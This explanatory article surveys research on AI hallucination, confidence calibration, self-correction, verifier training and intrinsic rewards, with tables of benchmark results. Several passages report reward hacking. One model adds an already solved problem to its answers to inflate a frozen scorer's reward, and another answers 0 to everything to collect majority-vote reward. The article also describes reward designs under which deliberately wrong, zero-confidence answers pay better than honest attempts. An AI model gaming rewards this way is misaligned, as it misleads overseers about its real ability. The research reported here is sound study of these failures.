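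| | Wrong answers, normally | Wrong answers, with the check | Right answers, normally | Right answers, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The other wrong answers passed because the model gave the same wrong answer twice or did not detect that its answers differed. Some of the repeated answers must have matched by chance, and more samples would have exposed them. The check also removed some right answers from every model.

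### Signals inside the network

A model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, might contain information about truth that does not show up in its answers. In a 2023 experiment described by Karbasi and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false sentences. The classifier recognized false sentences much better than methods based on the model's output probabilities did. This is good evidence that a sentence's probability leaves out some of what the network has computed about its truth, but weaker evidence that the model has knowledge it could not state, because output probabilities also depend on phrasing and word choice.

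A model can also learn to state its confidence more accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained to do this gave better confidence estimates than classifiers trained separately to score its answers.

Both approaches need labels. Azaria and Mitchell used sentences marked as true or false, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* used training questions with known answers. Neither approach is likely to catch every mistake a model has learned. If the false claim that Webb taught at the school appears in the training data without a correction, nothing would make the model's activations differ from those for a correct fact. If a correction also appears, the activations might differ.

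### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even a model that can detect its own uncertainty may not be rewarded for expressing it. Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. With a 30% chance, a guess earns 0.3 points on average.

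If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the guess is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$$

and abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points, for which guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. A penalty can also be too small to matter. At a quarter of a point, the threshold is 20%, and a guess with a 30% chance is still worth making.

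In reinforcement learning, these incentives directly change what the policy does. Suppose it responds to a question 16 times, with three right guesses, seven wrong guesses and six admissions that it doesn't know. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each right guess | +2.08 | +1.67 |
| Each wrong guess | −0.48 | −1.00 |
| Each "I don't know" | −0.48 | +0.33 |

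Without a penalty, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a hallucination. The ten guesses have a positive total advantage, so the policy learns to guess more often. With the penalty, their total advantage is negative, so the policy learns to abstain on this question.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. Its calibration was much worse afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* likewise found that ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning harmed calibration.

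Benchmarks encourage guessing too, because developers use them to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

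Models still differ widely in how often they guess. The AA-Omniscience benchmark reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to answer a question correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, the rates for three leading models of spring 2026 were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and the models are no longer the newest, but the differences are too large to be explained by the difficulty of the questions alone.

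Telling models the penalty for wrong answers helps, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues repeated their SimpleQA experiment with the scoring rules written into each question. The models abstained more when the penalty was larger, and the consistency check now improved every model's score. Without the check, however, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. They had been told to answer only if they were at least 75% or 90% sure, respectively, but their answers were wrong more often than those thresholds allow.

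### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty for errors makes the model choose between answering and abstaining. A calibration reward instead has it give both an answer and a confidence, and pays it for accuracy in both. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe the version introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which is also used to score survival forecasts against what happened to patients. A right answer with a confidence of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.9975, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.9025.

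If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $q = p$, and it is then $p^2$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 95% gives −0.33. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward is closely related to the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model faces many exams, each with its own threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers, and it answers in every exam whose threshold is below its stated confidence. The calibration reward is its average score, with each exam weighted by $2(1-t)$. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that any positive weighting gives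 a reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence, as long as the total stays finite.

If the reward formula weights the calibration penalty too heavily, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt at a hard question. The wrong answer earns 0 if the model gives it a confidence of zero, because it is then perfectly calibrated. Doubling the Brier penalty, for example, makes the best expected reward for an honest attempt $2p^2 - p$, where $p$ is the chance of being correct. This is negative whenever $p$ is between zero and one half.

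Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several such rewards. Their questions came with source passages, two of which they had removed at random, so that some questions were much harder than others:

| Reward | Best expected reward for a 30% guess | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
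| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the last two rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 when it could have made an educated guess. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. On a set of hard mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On two other datasets, where the model could answer about two thirds of the questions correctly, doubling the Brier penalty did almost no harm, probably because most of its answers had a better than even chance of being right.

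To avoid encouraging deliberate failure, the best expected reward must keep rising with the model's chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the danger to the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, and considers the limit on the Brier score critical, but Tan and colleagues' results show that a limit is neither sufficient nor necessary. Twice the Brier penalty has a limit, yet it encouraged deliberate failure. One of their other rewards has an unlimited penalty but never makes failure the better choice.

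Even a sound reward weakens the incentive to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns, on average, 0.1 points more than abstaining when the reward is correctness alone, but only 0.01 points more with the plain Brier penalty. This may be why a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 28% of the hard questions after training with the plain Brier penalty, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. A user who wants a diagnosis for a patient might well prefer an uncertain suggestion to "Unknown", if the model marks it as uncertain.

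Puri and colleagues trained a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient who was coughing blood and had a fever, it proposed tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. It found more of the correct diagnoses than a model trained to give one diagnosis at a time and sampled repeatedly, but its first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the other model.

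All these rewards include the term $c$, so computing them requires knowing whether each answer is right. They can improve self-evaluation on questions with an answer key, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* found that the improvement carried over to datasets the model had not trained on. Measuring the improvement on those datasets also required answer keys. A legal memo usually has no answer key to provide $c$, and a model that set $c$ itself would be rewarded for confidence in its own mistakes.

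## How well do models catch their own mistakes, and can training improve this?

The simplest way to use a model's self-evaluation is to ask it to review its answer and try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside help, such as an answer key or a search engine. In 2023, it usually made answers worse. Newer models benefit from it when an answer is easy to check. Training can also make models' judgments of their own answers much more accurate, but the training methods that work still depend on reference answers or expert grades.

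### A second look

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, prompted them to review their answer and report any problems, then asked the question again with the review attached. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

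Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar prompts, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. When Huang, Chen and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. Guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so picking a new one at random whenever the model's answer was wrong would have raised accuracy to about 88% in two rounds.

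Another reported gain came from the wording of the prompts. On a task that requires a text to include a list of concepts, self-correction had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When the first prompt gave full instructions, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

Suppose a model is right with frequency $p$, and a second look fixes a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

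$$(1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

A strong model can easily lose more by spoiling right answers than it gains by fixing wrong ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy, so spoiling 5% of its right answers would have lowered its accuracy overall even if it had fixed every wrong one. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the word problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

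Another test used debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers. After two rounds and nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate answers, with no criticism, reached 88.2%.

### What changed with newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models a second look at several kinds of problem. One kind was SAT, which asks for a way to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. The other tasks in this table are the multiple-choice parts of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and of Humanity's Last Exam:

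| Task | Model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 97.0% → 100% |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 77% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 27% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

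On SAT, neither of the two models changed a right answer to a wrong one. Merely trying again would have produced some such changes, so the models were checking their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed most of its few right answers to wrong ones and corrected about as many wrong ones, as one would expect if it was mostly guessing both times. The small rise in its accuracy is not statistically significant.

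Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers to each type of BBEH problem can be checked. The ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction. On types rated low for both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending a film, the gain was negligible or negative. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Asking a model to review its answer may simply push it to change something.

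Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, already do some reviewing in the first pass. This may be one reason the Gemini models gained so little, although Gemini 3 Pro also had almost nothing left to fix on SAT. However, most of the passages in which reasoning models appear to re-examine their working have little effect on the final answer, according to analyses cited in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

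### Models are more lenient with their own mistakes

Medical images are a harder test of self-checking than SAT, because checking an answer often means reading the image again. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models on five sets of medical image questions. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. They also rejected many right ones, so $J$, the rate at which they accepted right answers minus the rate at which they accepted wrong ones, averaged only about 0.11.

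A lenient judge would accept many wrong answers whoever wrote them. To find out whether authorship matters, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, with authorship hidden. They then fitted this formula to the 122,364 verdicts:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \gamma_d + \delta_v\,[g = v]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that model $v$ accepts a wrong answer by model $g$ to a question from dataset $d$. The term $\alpha_v$ allows for lenient judges and $\beta_g$ for models whose mistakes are persuasive to everyone. The bracket is 1 when a model is judging its own answer and 0 otherwise, so $\delta_v$ measures the extra leniency a model shows towards its own mistakes. (The full version also allows for differences between individual questions.)

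The fraction on the left is the odds of acceptance, the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The odds ratio $e^{\delta_v}$ is the odds that a model accepts its own mistakes divided by the odds that it accepts comparable mistakes by other models. It was above 1 for all six models, from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma. If a model accepts half of the other models' mistakes, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means 90%.

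These ratios alone don't prove that self-evaluation suffers. A model might favour all its own answers equally, right or wrong. It would then accept more of both, and $J$ would stay the same. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Jin and colleagues found that models favoured both kinds of their own answers, but favoured the wrong ones by 7 percentage points more on average. A loss of 7 points is large when $J$ is only 0.11. However, the gap varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma-4 and close to zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio. There is therefore strong evidence that models prefer their own answers, but weaker evidence that they favour their mistakes more than their right answers, and this may not be true of every model.

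Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again hardly helped. The new attempt was right for only 8% of 1,503 wrong answers, and for 76% it repeated the mistake or gave an answer compatible with it. The second attempt draws on whatever produced the first, as it does when the model has thoroughly learned a hallucination.

Asking a narrower question helped more. Suppose a model has answered that a shadow is in the left lung, but on a fresh attempt it answers that the shadow is in the right. In MirageCheck, the model turns this disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on. It answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, then decides which of the two the observation supports. This roughly doubled $J$, to 0.22, with no outside information. But the better verdicts did not make the answers more accurate than they were at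 the start. When the models used ordinary self-checks to revise their answers over five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended almost unchanged at 41.3%.

### Other models as judges

A judge model from another company is not grading its own answers, and a panel of several judges can outvote individual mistakes, but only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study used the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer.

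For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and as one vote if they always err together ($\rho = 1$). Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

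The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In a simulation where judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

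Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the result was almost the same, 1.99 votes, on a test where judges pick the better of two answers and the right choice is known in advance. The judges are no longer the newest models, and newer ones may resemble each other more or less than these do.

Other judges can also fall behind the model they are judging. In *Variation in Verification*, which Gupta and Joshi's survey cites, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the lower rate isn't just the result of harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong model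 is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so every later step looks sound.

Zhou and colleagues also studied why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On one set of hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of these rejections. On the hardest problems, a verifier that works this way is limited by the same lack of ability as the model it checks.

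### Training a model to judge its answers

Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers does not reliably make a model better at judging its own work. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and found that their verdicts on their own solutions did not improve to the same degree. They then trained a model only to judge solutions. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers then showed the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and rewarded it only for correct verdicts.

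Even so, it learned to solve them about as well as a model trained on solutions. Here are the average accuracy and length of the answers on six mathematics benchmarks, along with the accuracy when training alternated between the two tasks:

| Parameters | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
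| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to judge notices its mistakes while still working and spends less effort on useless checks. To test this, they inserted errors into solutions and had models continue them. The model trained to judge recovered from the errors far more often than the others.

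The two kinds of training are probably less equal than they look from the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge did better than the one trained to solve on MATH-500, but a related Qwen model could reproduce parts of that test from memory. On AIME 2025, the model trained to judge scored 11.7% and the model trained to solve scored 18.1%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but it is the better test of what the models had learned because the contest was held after Qwen2.5 came out.

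The difference between training to solve and training to judge also shrank as the models got larger. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to judge raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve barely changed it, at 45.9%. For the largest model, the two kinds of training produced almost the same accuracy, 69.5% and 68.8%. It is unknown whether the difference persists in models hundreds of times larger.

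### Learning to find the error

Knowing where the mistake is helps more in correcting an answer than knowing only that the answer is wrong, but a reference answer such as "108 dollars" doesn't contain that information. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get it from the model itself by giving it a worked solution.

Take the restaurant bill. A model that has just forgotten the appetizer may read through its answer of 96 dollars and find nothing wrong. If it also sees a reference solution that begins by adding 10 dollars for the appetizer, it only has to compare the two. Self-trained verification uses this difference in four steps:

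1. The model writes attempts at many problems.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees a problem, an attempt and the reference solution.
3. A second copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempt, and writes a critique with a verdict.
4. At each token of the student's critique, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, which knows the solution.

The training objective, which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible, is

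$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y),\; V^*(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $y^*$ the reference solution. $D$ measures how far the critiques of the student, $V_\theta$, differ from those of the teacher, $V^*$. The last term comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After training, the student works without any reference solution.

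It matters that the student writes the critiques itself during training. When Wu and Raghunathan instead trained it to copy critiques written by the teacher, the results did not improve. They suspect that a student trained this way starts to go wrong as soon as its wording departs from the teacher's.

In a test of the method, Qwen3-8B answered a question, received a critique and revised its answer, for up to 20 rounds. On the hardest science questions, which the model had failed in every earlier attempt, it got 1.5% right without verification, 2.1% with its own untrained critiques and 21.0% with the trained verifier's critiques. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, got 8.0% right without verification. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 20.6% with untrained critiques to 27.4% with the trained verifier's.

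Part of this gain comes from more accurate verdicts. An untrained verifier accepts too many wrong answers, and the process stops when it accepts one. To test whether the content of the critiques also matters, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with perfectly accurate ones. On the hard problems, untrained critiques then added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, and trained critiques added a further 3.2.

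The next experiment tested whether the critiques could teach the model to solve problems without help. It started from a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning no longer improved. In further training, the model answered a problem, received critiques from the verifier, which was no longer being trained, and revised its answer. It was rewarded if the final answer matched the reference. Its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. The same amount of additional ordinary training did not improve accuracy.

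However, practice in revising answers seems to account for about four fifths of that gain. When the model criticized its own attempts during this training instead of relying on the trained verifier, its average unaided accuracy over the two groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the verifier. The trained verifier made more of a difference when it was also used at test time, with accuracy reaching 43.3% instead of 39.4%.

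Reference answers decided the reward in both versions, so this was not self-improvement based only on the model's own judgments. Self-trained verification needs even more outside information, because the teacher has to see a reference solution for every training problem, though the model no longer needs these solutions after training.

### A verifier for proofs

A proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write and judge such proofs. Before this training, models often declared flawed proofs correct, even when the flaws were obvious.

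The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor gaps 0.5 and one with a fatal error 0. They then trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and give it a score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

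Under this reward, the verifier can receive full marks for correctly scoring a proof 0 even if it invents an error and overlooks the real one. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's critiques, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the errors in a critique exist and justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason now received no reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they are weaker evidence than new ratings from the mathematicians would have been.

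The model that writes the proofs must follow each one with a critique and score of its own. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. If the critique is otherwise sound, the reward works out as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
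|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we ignore half marks, the model maximizes its expected reward by claiming success only when its proof has a better than even chance of being accepted. Unlike some of the rewards for stated confidence, this one never favors deliberate failure, because a deliberately bad proof receives a reward of at most 0.24, and an honest attempt with an honest score always has an expected reward at least that high.

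As the proofs improved, scoring them by hand became slower, so the researchers automated it. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every error it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no errors, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, however, the procedure will label proofs with only that kind of error correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept them.

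The contest results are more convincing because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs, examined each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

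Wu and Raghunathan tried a meta-verifier with Qwen3-8B and saw little effect. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the result is only weak evidence against the original method.

The methods in this section differ mainly in what they take from outside the model:

| Method | Outside information in training | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Second look, as in Huang, Chen and colleagues | None | Nothing new |
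| MirageCheck, from Jin and colleagues | None | Nothing new |
| Training to judge, from Chen and colleagues | A reference answer for every problem | Verdicts |
| Self-trained verification, from Wu and Raghunathan | A reference solution and answer for every problem | Verdicts and critiques |
| Proof verification, from Shao and colleagues | Expert scores for a sample of proofs and critiques | Scores, critiques and proofs |

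DeepSeek's method is the most promising of these for work without an answer key, because experts had to grade only a sample. But it relies on two features of mathematics: experts largely agree on whether a proof is complete, and others can confirm a gap once someone points it out. A wrong citation in a legal memo can be confirmed in the same way. Experts might disagree, however, about whether the memo was too cautious for its client, and the verifier would have only their differing scores to learn from.

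## Can confidence or agreement stand in for correctness?

Rewards for confidence or agreement, called intrinsic rewards, need no reference answers or expert grades, unlike methods that train a model to judge its answers. In mathematics, intrinsic rewards can raise accuracy almost as much as rewards based on true answers, at least early in training. On large sets of problems, accuracy usually collapses later in training while the reward keeps rising.

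### Agreement and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model using agreement among its own answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and training treated its most frequent final answer as if it were the reference answer. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trained on the same benchmark questions it would be tested on, but without their answers.

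Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. A single attempt after training was more reliable than a majority vote before training. On MATH-500, the method did almost as well as training on the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of these gains probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right. The model had apparently learned to finish its answers properly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also reproduce many MATH-500 problems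 from memory. Llama-3.1-8B, which could not, improved less, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used confidence instead. Their method, Intuitor, pays the model for its self-certainty, which measures how far its predictions are from treating every token as equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v \in V}\ln\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

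Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary $V$, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gave to token $v$ at position $t$. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gave each a probability of 0.25, its self-certainty would be 0. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it would be 0.43, and with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it would be 2.08. The score at each position does not depend on which token the model then draws.

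Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards and tested it on word problems, competition problems and programming:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

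As a training reward in mathematics, the majority vote worked almost as well as the answer key, and self-certainty was a few points behind. Only self-certainty improved programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty rewards the whole answer rather than just the result, and so encourages the model to explain its reasoning before writing code.

One group of researchers used a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the scorer changed along with the model, but longer runs by other researchers collapsed even then.

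### What the rewards reinforce

He and colleagues worked out where a majority-vote reward leads. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The policy that best meets this goal multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Only answers that match the majority have a reward of 1. If the majority answer had probability $p$, a full update therefore raises it to

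$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the majority answer starts at 0.40, another answer starts at 0.30, and $\beta$ is 1:

| | Start | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Second most frequent answer | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

These numbers are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the right answer starts in second place, three updates nearly eliminate it.

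The calculation treats each updated policy as the starting model for the next update. If the penalty always referred to the original model, a $\beta$ of 1 would hold the majority answer's probability at 0.64, but penalties used in practice are much weaker. Zhao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.005, with which a single full update would make the majority answer practically certain. A real training step makes only part of that change.

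He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and training keeps making it more probable, the policy converges on that answer. Strictly, the probability could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off below 1, so the theorem is safest read as a description of full updates. The policy can still write different solutions, but they all reach the same answer. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also favour outputs the model is already likely to produce.

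To isolate sharpening, researchers trained a model on one problem at a time with a reward for confidence. In 22 of 25 runs, training made the model more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was right. In two of the other runs, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right, and in the third it changed from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with true answers on three contest benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

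They found the same rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards, although the policy failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens made the policy repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

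In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed after 500 steps, and by step 846 the model was answering 0 to everything. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because the vote counted only final answers, and all its other attempts also ended in 0.

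In their experiments, majority voting brought lasting gains only for models with extra mathematical pretraining, and training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first but improved with majority voting after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions. They had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this preparation relied on an answer key even though the later training did not.

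Training on small sets of problems is safer. In experiments by He and colleagues, each lasting 600 training steps, accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on just the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 contest raised accuracy both on those problems and on AIME 2024. The researchers also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet it improved on both contests.

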